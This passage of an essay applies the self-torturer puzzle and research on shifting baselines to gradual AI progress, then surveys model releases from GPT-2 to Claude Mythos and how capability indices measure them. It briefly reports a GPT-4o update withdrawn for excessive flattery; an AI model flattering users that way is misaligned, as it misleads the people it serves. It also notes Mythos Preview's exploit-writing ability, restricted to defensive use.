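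Whether Asgeirsson or Elson is right depends on whether the story is coherent. If neighbouring settings could all feel exactly the same and still add up to agony, Asgeirsson would be right, and Elson concedes that he could hardly justify refusing the money. If each step hurts a little, as Voorhoeve and Binmore's argument suggests at least some must, Alice has no independent guarantee that every step is worth taking, and Elson's diagnosis is more convincing.

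Tenenbaum and Raffman think that Alice has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live a relatively pain-free life, and that she does not have to find a best setting. A vague project requires many acts of some kind but no particular one. Someone writing a book has to spend many afternoons on it, but could have read the newspaper on any one of them and still finished. A person can fail at such a project because of their whole pattern of choices, even if no single choice was a mistake. Alice is irrational if she reaches 1,000, although she may not have made an irrational decision in any week.

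Their account explains why the series matters. Suppose a man called Barry already has back pain about as bad as Alice's at one of her middle settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Barry should surely accept, even if Alice ought to stop at the same level of pain, because his choice is not part of a long series like hers.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's account of vague projects gives Alice less help in deciding when to stop. White imagines a writer who learns that a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation. Writing is part of a vague project, but that does not make it reasonable to stay at the desk when the work could continue just as well at home. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that permission to pursue a project has limits, but White objects that they say little about where those limits lie. *Do we have Vague Projects? (2016)*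 also questions whether avoiding pain is a vague project at all. People want less pain rather than more, which is a matter of degree, and do not aim to be "pain-free enough".

### Planning where to stop

Quinn's own solution was for Alice to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Asgeirsson explains that this means giving up the idea that a rational person may always change a plan when a different one would serve their preferences better. By White's account, Quinn held that a plan still binds if it correctly anticipated all the facts, so Alice may revise hers when she learns something new, but not simply because the next $10,000 looks attractive.

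The philosopher Michael Bratman supported such plans with an argument from regret. If Alice abandons her plan to stop at 25, she has little reason to expect that she will keep to any later one, so she should expect to continue to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she might stop at 26 instead. She would have more money and could not tell the pain from what she would have felt at 25, so it is hard to see what she would have done wrong.

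White objects that plans cannot explain the mistake of someone who never made a plan. A wearer who trusts that the right moment to stop will become obvious, and ends up at 1,000, has broken no plan but has still gone badly wrong. White therefore proposes that Alice should act as if she had planned, and advance only if the step could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the start. Her mistake would be to judge each setting only against "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor".

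White borrows a method for finding a reasonable plan from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Alice compares settings that are far enough apart for her to have clear preferences, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. She might prefer 300 to every lower setting on the list but find that 350 is worse than one of them. She should then plan to stop at 300.

White's rule applies only if Alice knew enough at the start to make a plan and nothing relevant has changed in a way she could not have foreseen. It may also give no guidance once she has passed every reasonable stopping point, since a plan to stop at 998 is no more sensible than a plan to stop at 999. On Elson's model, she should stop at once even then, because every step past the peak makes her worse off.

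### Harm spread over many people

Alice suffers from her own choices, whereas Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and persons*, considered cases in which many people each add an imperceptible amount to somebody else's suffering. In one of them, each of a thousand torturers used to turn the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times, which left the victim in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it harms nobody on its own.

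Kagan (2011) explains that such cases trouble even people who judge acts purely by their results, because the outcome is bad if enough people act, but no single act seems to make any difference. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagined driving a gas-guzzling car for pleasure and argued that global warming is not his fault.

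Chrisoula Andreou, a Canadian philosopher, used Quinn's puzzle to show that such damage can happen even without a conflict of interest like the one among drivers, who each enjoy their own drive while everyone shares the warming. A community that acts as one and has the same interests throughout can still ruin its surroundings through a series of acts that each have a negligible effect, because it prefers the next act every time. Cooperation would therefore not be enough, and the community would also need a way to stop.

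### Keeping to an arbitrary line

Most of these replies leave Alice with a range of acceptable stopping points and little reason to prefer one to its neighbours. Suppose the range runs from 250 to 350 and she picks 300. Her reason for setting a limit is that without one she may end up at 1,000, and that reason holds even though 301 would have done just as well. Many familiar limits are like this. According to the University of Reading article, the reasons behind such numbers are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher or lower one.

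In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon, mainly because each expected the other to think of it too. An option that people settle on for this reason is called a focal point. Schelling also applied the idea to war. Two hostile armies can both observe a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, but "a little gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Zero, round numbers and changes in kind therefore tend to be easier lines to hold than an arbitrary number such as 317.

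Scott Alexander applied focal points to a single person's choices over time in "Schelling fences on slippery slopes" (2012). In his example, someone offers the pacifist Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to commit murder. The change is small and the money could do a great deal of good, so he accepts. When he considers a second pill, he is already a little less opposed to murder, and each further pill weakens his opposition again. Alexander advises committing in advance to a limit, or fence, perhaps at 95% of the original Gandhi, and defending it. Gandhi needs the fence even more than Alice does, because each pill alters the values he will use to judge the next, while her preferences stay the same throughout.

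The obvious objection is that Alice will be tempted to renegotiate an arbitrary line when it starts to bind. The line costs her nothing until she reaches 300, but from then on it costs her $10,000 a week, and she can truthfully say that 301 is no worse than 300.

The best reply is that the same argument will apply at 301. If it justifies moving the line once, it justifies moving it every time, so Alice is really choosing between keeping a line and having none. Tenenbaum and Raffman could answer that a rational person might move it once and then stop. That is possible, but an onlooker has no reason to count on it, and after several moves neither does Alice. Quinn's allowance for new facts helps separate good revisions from bad ones. If Alice learns at 300 that the device also damages her heart, or that a new drug dulls the pain, she has a reason she did not have when she drew the line. The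 prospect of another $10,000 is not such a reason, because she knew about it from the start. She can also make the line harder to move by giving someone else the power to hold her to it.

### How far the puzzle fits AI models

A company deciding whether to release its next AI model is in some ways like Alice. The benefits arrive soon and are easy to count, the added risk looks small compared with the risk of the previous model, and the same argument for release will apply to the next model. If the company compares each model only with its predecessor, it makes the mistake White describes.

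But Alice receives both the money and the pain. An AI company receives the revenue while much of the risk falls on people who have no say in the release, so its position is closer to that of Parfit's torturers. Alice can also stop the dial by herself, whereas a company that stops alone gives up income while its competitors carry on. It needs a limit that the others will recognise and expect each other to keep, so Schelling's point about simple, visible limits matters more for AI companies than for Alice.

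Alice also knows what lies ahead, because she can try setting 1,000 during the trial period at the start of any week and then return to where she was, whereas nobody has tried the later models in the AI series. White's rule applies only to people who know enough to plan, so developers can use it at most for rough plans. Honest revisions are also harder to tell from excuses, because new facts about AI arrive all the time and a company that wants to move its line, as some have done, can usually find one to cite as a reason.

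The harm may not build up gradually either. If each release carries a small chance of a sudden disaster, the smoker is a better comparison than Alice. If each cigarette has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious harm, a smoker has about a 90% chance of getting through the first hundred unharmed, so good health at that point is weak evidence that the habit is safe. A company in the same position would see no gradual increase in harm that could warn it to stop.

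Some steps in AI are reversible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. A company can do this when it runs the model on its own computers. It cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download. The case for fixing a line in advance is therefore stronger for publishing weights than for offering a model as a service, where a developer has some chance to notice a problem and undo the change.

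## How people stop noticing gradual change: fish stocks, weather and frozen lakes

People who live through a slow change usually can't revisit the starting point, as Alice can when she tries setting 0 again each week. They compare the present with what they remember, or with what older people tell them, and several studies have found that this reference point moves.

### Fishers who never saw the big fish

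In a one-page essay in 1995, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries", the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists treat the stocks they find at the start of their careers as natural and measure later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk again, and the newcomers treat the smaller stocks as natural. Each generation may therefore record only a modest part of the whole decline.

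Pauly wanted scientists to take old stories more seriously. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, where tuna later became rare. In The Solutions Journal, Pauly later extended the idea from scientists to everyone, arguing that each generation judges change by the world it first became aware of.

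A decade after the essay, researchers tested the idea in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. They surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young ones did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, although older people still remembered it.

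In Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of older beach-net fishers recognised one shark species as overfished, while beginners believed it was naturally rare, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Fish that had once been unimportant, or useful only as bait, had become the main catch.

These surveys rely on memory, and old fishers have had more years in which to land a record catch or see a species disappear, which could explain part of the difference in the numbers. It doesn't explain why beginners think an overfished shark was always scarce. The baseline can move without anyone forgetting, because the old fishers who remember the big fish are replaced by people who never saw them.

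### Creeping normality and the boiling frog

Creeping normality, by contrast, can happen to one person. Jared Diamond popularised the idea as "creeping normalcy" in his 2005 book *Collapse*. He argued that a slow trend is hard to see when conditions also vary from year to year, because some years are better than the last even while the average gets worse. People's sense of what is normal therefore shifts without their noticing. Diamond had known Montana's snowy mountains as a teenager in the 1950s, and when he returned four decades later he saw at once that much of the summer snow had gone. His friends who had stayed were less aware of it, because they compared each year with the previous few. He offered a similar explanation for how Easter Islanders could have cut down their last palms, although archaeologists now dispute much of that history.

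People often illustrate the idea with a biologically false story about a frog that leaps out of boiling water but sits still in cold water that heats slowly, until it dies. Boiling water would kill or badly injure a frog before it could leap out, and a healthy frog in slowly warming water tries to escape when the water gets too hot. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs stayed put if he had removed their brains.

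In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied whether people behave like the frog in the story. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted the ones about weather. They used each county's average temperature for each week of the year in 1981–1990 as a fixed baseline. Some places had warmed since then in some weeks and cooled in others, so the researchers could compare counties that faced the same unusual temperature but differed in how often they had recently experienced it.

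People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but this response faded as the unusual weather recurred over several years. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the baseline drew no extra tweets once a county had had more than five years of such cold. The response to hot, humid weeks faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. The pattern fits people judging the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with most weight on years two to four.

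To check whether people had stopped mentioning the cold because it no longer bothered them, perhaps thanks to better coats, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures worsened that mood, even after five to ten years of exposure. The frog story is relevant here because people had stopped remarking on conditions that still made them unhappy.

The arithmetic explains why a moving baseline can hide a very large change. Let T(*y*) be the temperature in year *y*. In Moore and colleagues' model, the baseline that people use in that year is

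B(*y*) = *w*₂T(*y* − 2) + *w*₃T(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈T(*y* − 8)

where the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05°C every year and the weights give an average lag of four years. The baseline then trails the temperature by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2°C, so every year seems 0.2°C too warm, in the eighth decade as in the first. From a fixed starting point, the warming after 80 years is 4°C. The gap people notice depends on how fast the temperature is rising and how far back their baseline lies, and the total rise makes no difference to it. Ordinary variation can easily hide so small a gap. In the researchers' simulations of a century of high emissions, 26% of years were cooler than the moving baseline.

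The result applies to average temperatures. Moore and colleagues expect people to find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires. They also could not tell how much news coverage influenced what people found worth mentioning, though media organisations sent less than 5% of the tweets in a sample they inspected. The mood of a tweet is also only a rough measure of how much the weather harms people.

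### Whether the lake froze

Showing a slow trend as an event that either happens or doesn't can make it easier to see. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, by researchers who tested this, traces the idea to Princeton, New Jersey. The town had escaped floods and wildfires, but one of the researchers, then an undergraduate there, learned from old newspapers and long-term residents that skating on the local lake had declined sharply over the past century. Residents missed the skating, even if they might not have noticed that a winter was slightly milder.

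Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. One group saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated the two data sets to have equally strong trends.

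*Graphs that make the frog jump*, from SciComm Bites, reports that people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, against 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. Records from five real lakes produced a similar difference, 7.8 against 6.7. Across experiments with 799 people, Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of changing only the chart at 0.40 standard deviations, which is modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone from the lake group would give a higher rating than someone from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

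Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggest a reason. Of those who saw the lake data, 73% thought the pattern changed noticeably at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on when the change happened. In both groups, people who perceived a change rated the impact of climate change higher. Liu and colleagues call this perceived change an "illusion" because the underlying trend was gradual.

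A yes-or-no event gives people something they can notice and date, even when the trend behind it has no break, but it may mislead them about how the change happened. The choice of event also determines when people will notice, since a shallow pond still freezes in winters too mild to freeze a deep lake. Once the lake has stopped freezing altogether, the chart stays the same however much warmer the winters become, so a long trend needs more than one such event. A capability threshold likewise gives people an event to notice and date as the abilities of AI models rise. Whether such charts make people act is still unknown, and the researchers leave that question to future work.

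### The smoke-filled room

People also judge a change by how others react to it. In a 1968 experiment, the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke thickened and filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

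When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups (38%). Among students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% reported it. If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone could hardly explain the difference between 98% and 38%.

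The students who stayed put said they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been afraid of looking silly. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested that it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, applied the experiment to AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He thinks the students were trying to look calm while they checked how everyone else was reacting, and so mistook each other's act for real calm. In his view, a fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

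Yudkowsky claims that nothing short of a working AGI will act as a fire alarm for AI. There may be plenty of earlier signs, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, one reasonable conclusion was that chess needed less intelligence than people had thought. People can say the same about almost any achievement, because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated.

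Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to give a clear warning. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, one of which was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything.

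Yudkowsky's prediction that the signs of AGI would be arguable has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at chess and Go and passing a Turing test, and notes that AI has since achieved them without producing agreement. In 2017 he imagined the last sceptics pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. Models now do both, and people still disagree about whether AGI is near.

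Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasts at AI Impacts, accepts that embarrassment makes people slower to act on danger, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. One reason is that alarms often fail to make people act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unresponsive actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks concern outside the laboratory usually builds in small steps. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person goes to look, and each worried remark makes the next one easier.

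Grace points out that societies have taken precautions over the ozone layer and genetic engineering without any single moment that made concern respectable. A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences helped bring about national bans on the chemicals that damage ozone, but small groups of worried people had already been investigating. She also questions whether the groups in the smoke experiment were irrational, since the calm of two other people is some evidence that there is no fire. Her point is fair in general, but it does little to defend the students placed with actors, because the actors' calm was not evidence about the smoke.

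Yudkowsky and Grace disagree mainly about whether concern needs a single event to release it or can grow gradually. If it can grow gradually, the lack of a decisive sign is less worrying, although concern might still grow too slowly. Events since 2021 give Grace some support. The head of OpenAI has said on a podcast that the singularity has begun, so not everyone is still too embarrassed to speak.

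Grace's observation that people build fire alarms is the more useful part of her reply for policy. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set off an alarm and what everyone should do when it rings. Someone who writes such a rule long before any fire does not look frightened, and the people who later follow it can say they are only following the rule. Individuals can do the same by announcing beforehand what would make them leave. Grace suggests, partly in jest, that alarms could sound in every building when GPT-7 arrives and keep sounding until the authorities have checked that it is safe. Such an arbitrary trigger resembles the fence that Alexander recommended to Gandhi, with the advantage that everybody can hear when someone reaches it.

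### How far the findings apply to AI

None of these experiments measured how people react to progress in AI, so any lesson drawn from them is an analogy. The most obvious difference is that AI changes faster. Someone who judged AI the way the Twitter users in Moore and colleagues' study judged the weather would compare today's models with those of two to eight years ago, and would be astonished. At a steady rate of progress, they would see about 40 times as much change over four years as over 35 days, OpenAI's average gap between flagship releases in 2026. Rapid change is therefore easy to miss only if people update their baseline rapidly too.

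The third week of March comes once a year, so people experience it only five times in five years of unusual weather. The weather study therefore can't show whether people got used to the cold because years went by or because they had felt it several times. If repetition is what counts, people might get used to AI advances much faster, since five OpenAI releases at the 2026 pace would take less than six months.

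Pauly's mechanism, in which newcomers see the changed world they inherit as normal, doesn't need decades if newcomers arrive quickly enough. People who first tried a chatbot in 2026 never experienced how badly earlier ones wrote, and may see its abilities as normal, just as young fishers saw an empty reef as normal. The same could happen inside a fast-growing AI company, where many of the staff joined after the last few models came out.

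AI's past is easier to recover than a fishery's. Researchers can't go back and survey the grouper of the 1950s, but anyone can download GPT-2 and see what it writes. Journalists also cover new models closely. But good records alone don't keep people's baseline from shifting. Somebody has to compare the old figures with the new ones. American temperature records were public throughout the period of the weather study, and people's sense of normal still moved.

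A harder problem is that people may stop remarking on a new AI ability for good reasons. The fishers and the Twitter users were living with worsening conditions, but someone who no longer marvels that a model can write a working program may have learned to use it well. Moore and colleagues looked for this kind of adaptation in the weather data and did not find it. Such adaptation is not creeping normality, because the same person might have welcomed the ability if it had come all at once.

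A direct test could borrow the design of the weather study. Researchers would count how much people post about an improvement of a given size, see whether the number falls after several similar improvements, and check separately whether the consequences have also faded. The last step would be the hardest, because bad weather affects people's mood the same week, while a risk that hasn't yet caused harm may not affect anything they write.

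## Model releases from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos: were the steps small?

The argument from small steps includes the claim that each frontier model since GPT-2 has been only slightly more capable than the one before it, which anyone can check against the record of releases. Between 2019 and 2026, people described several of those releases as breaks with the past, but most of them look different in hindsight.

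### GPT-2, withheld and then released in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, yet the model could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions a little, without specific training in these tasks. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of the company's previous model, with more than ten times the data and parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that a good sample usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

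OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May, August and November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the pauses allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

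OpenAI justified the last stage of GPT-2's release partly by how small the step was. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the last increase, 0.19, seemed low and made it more inclined to release the full model. The increase from the medium version to the full model was 0.84, more than four times as large. OpenAI's other reasons included having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

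Many academics thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the release as practice, saying that the field had few examples of how to handle high-stakes AI research and would have to create some.

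GPT-2 now looks harmless, but that does not show that the nine-month delay was a mistake, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never happens. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, rejected OpenAI's later explanation that it had expected AGI to arrive suddenly. He replied that the company had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each stage (Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

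### GPT-4 and the call for a pause

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-4's immediate predecessor, GPT-3.5, had been useful mainly as a proof of concept, but companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products. Soon afterwards, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in frontier research.

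Part of the shock of GPT-4 came from its timing. When ChatGPT appeared a few months earlier, it ran on technology that was nearly a year old, and OpenAI already had a far more capable model that it had not released. People outside the company therefore experienced several steps as one. After GPT-4, competitors began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them, which made the public steps smaller even where progress was just as fast.

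Obsolete wrote in August 2025 that GPT-4 would be "dead on arrival" if it were released then. At least 136 newer models scored higher than it on one composite of benchmarks, and processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5.

### Reasoning models and the disappointment over GPT-5

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Pachocki dates the first convincing results to mid-2023. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to absorb the idea that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

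The public response was much quieter. Three months after o1-preview, OpenAI announced o3, which solved about 72% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. The best score a year earlier had been 4.4%. As Lovely pointed out, many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks, and several newspapers were running stories about AI slowing down. In hindsight, the pace of progress more likely changed with reasoning models than with GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that its index of the best models had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

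GPT-5 followed in August 2025. New Scientist said its modest gains suggested that progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Alex Wilkins, the New Scientist writer, argued that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The first two rows below are examples he gave Obsolete. The other rows show time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

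| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 44% to 86% | a few points higher |
| Coding test (HumanEval) | 0% to 67% | 67% to 93.4% |
| Time horizon, as a ratio | 33 times as long | 27 times as long |
| Time horizon, as added time | about 5 minutes | about 2 hours 12 minutes |

A model that scores 86% cannot gain another 42 points, so the first two rows could not have shown a second gain of the same size. GPT-5 still eliminated four-fifths of GPT-4's failures on the coding test. Measured by the ratio of working times, the second step was slightly smaller than the first and took 29 months instead of 34, but it added about 27 times as much working time.

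Obsolete argued that people compared GPT-5 with rival models from the previous few months, but had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Altman had also raised expectations very high, and OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning on launch day, which made the contrast worse. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", the same progress would probably have looked like a leap in December 2024 followed by an ordinary upgrade.

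The mistake affected politics. Two days after the launch, David Sacks published his post dismissing the "Doomer narratives", and one AI safety advocate said that people in Washington were already discussing what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure".

### Coding agents and Claude Mythos Preview

A coding agent is a model with tools that let it edit files, run programs and correct its own errors. For much of 2025 it was doubtful that AI tools helped experienced programmers, and one METR experiment suggested that the tools slowed programmers down even though they thought they were working faster. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months later, and some professionals stopped writing code by hand.

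The test results showed no clear jump. Opus 4.5 was close to METR's existing trend, and Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above it, well within the margin of error. The change showed up more clearly in spending. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would have multiplied it by 81 in a year. The price of renting AI chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months, although Todd said this might be a blip.

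Claude Mythos Preview was different because Anthropic itself described a larger jump in capabilities than in most previous releases (*System Card*, April 7, 2026). Although its safety framework did not require it, the company decided against general release, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive use.

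Anthropic had written a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them, and that it almost never succeeded at developing exploits by itself. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, accepted the case for holding the model back.

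Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several security tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits (90% range: 3 to 13 months), compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. Some sceptics had used results from an early version of the model, or from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

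The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so more searching could explain much of the rise. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Its successor, Mythos 5, improved only modestly on the same skills in June.

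Mythos Preview was therefore a big step in one skill and possibly a small one in a closely related skill. Whether it also broke the trend in general ability depends on the index used. Seven months is a long lead when companies release models every month, but on the old trend, models would have reached the same level of skill by about the end of 2026.

### Shorter intervals and large totals

The gaps between OpenAI's numbered generations shrank from 34 months before GPT-4 to 29 before GPT-5 and about 13 before GPT-6 Astra. The companies in Segreto's count made 8 flagship releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. Frequent releases prove little by themselves, so Segreto looks for a shrinking gap together with a steady gain per release. Segreto also notes that companies can switch to smaller increments only once, so any further shortening of the gaps would need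 another cause, such as faster training or automated research.

A year of such releases can add up to a large gain, as it did on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). At OpenAI's average 2026 pace of one release every 35 days, there would be about 12 releases in those 14 months. If each contributed equally, the gain would be less than 8 points per release, which could have passed for a routine improvement.

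### A straight line and an exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The number α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one that is one unit above it scores 73%, and one that is two units above it scores 88%. Epoch AI fits all the values together to match the known results as closely as possible. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided results from other models link the tests.

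Epoch AI's capability index uses arbitrary units, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130. On Globaia's chart of the index, the best score rises 52 points, from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points.

Progress on the ECI is close to a straight line, with a bend in 2024, when Epoch AI estimates the rate rose by 90%. At 14 points a year, a company that releases a model every 35 days gains about 1.3 points per release. Epoch AI's 90% range for a single model, o1-mini, is 5 points wide. A typical step can therefore be too small for the index to detect reliably, although the total gain of 52 points is far larger than that range.

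METR's time horizon gives a very different picture. METR records how long skilled people take over a set of software tasks, then tests models on the same tasks. For a model with horizon *h*, it estimates the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as:

P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. At first it doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the later doubling time at about three and a half months, or growth of about 10 times a year. Epoch AI estimates a smaller speed-up of 40%.

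The two formulas are nearly the same. The ECI reports a model's capability directly, while METR's capability term is the logarithm of the time horizon, which METR's familiar graph converts back into minutes. When Epoch AI compares the two measures, it takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns the exponential into a roughly straight line. METR's graph looks more alarming than the ECI graph, but both mostly show the same progress.

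Time horizons are better compared in doublings than in minutes. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, an increase of about 1.3 doublings, compared with 10.9 between GPT-3 and Opus 4.5. In minutes, the upgrade added 426, which would implausibly make a single version change in early 2026 a bigger advance than all work on AI up to Opus 4.5.

The second reading is more sensible for judging ability in general. The time people need tends to grow steeply as tasks get harder, so an extra hour at the top of the scale represents much less additional skill than an extra hour near the bottom. But minutes are the right unit for some decisions. For a manager who wants to leave an agent working overnight, the horizon's increase from 5 hours to 12 matters more than the number of doublings.

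Both measures have weaknesses. The ECI's even spacing depends on the assumed curve, and other curves can fit the data about as well. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics and coding, which reasoning models are good at, and this may exaggerate the bend. The time horizon is least reliable at the high end, where the gains look most dramatic. METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR no longer gives precise estimates.

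The claim that a model is "only slightly more capable" is therefore incomplete without a measure. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was small in doublings but very large in minutes. Neither may be the right measure for a decision about safeguards. If the success rate at writing exploits rises from low in March to high in April, that matters to a security team regardless of how much the general index changed.

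### How smooth progress can have sudden effects

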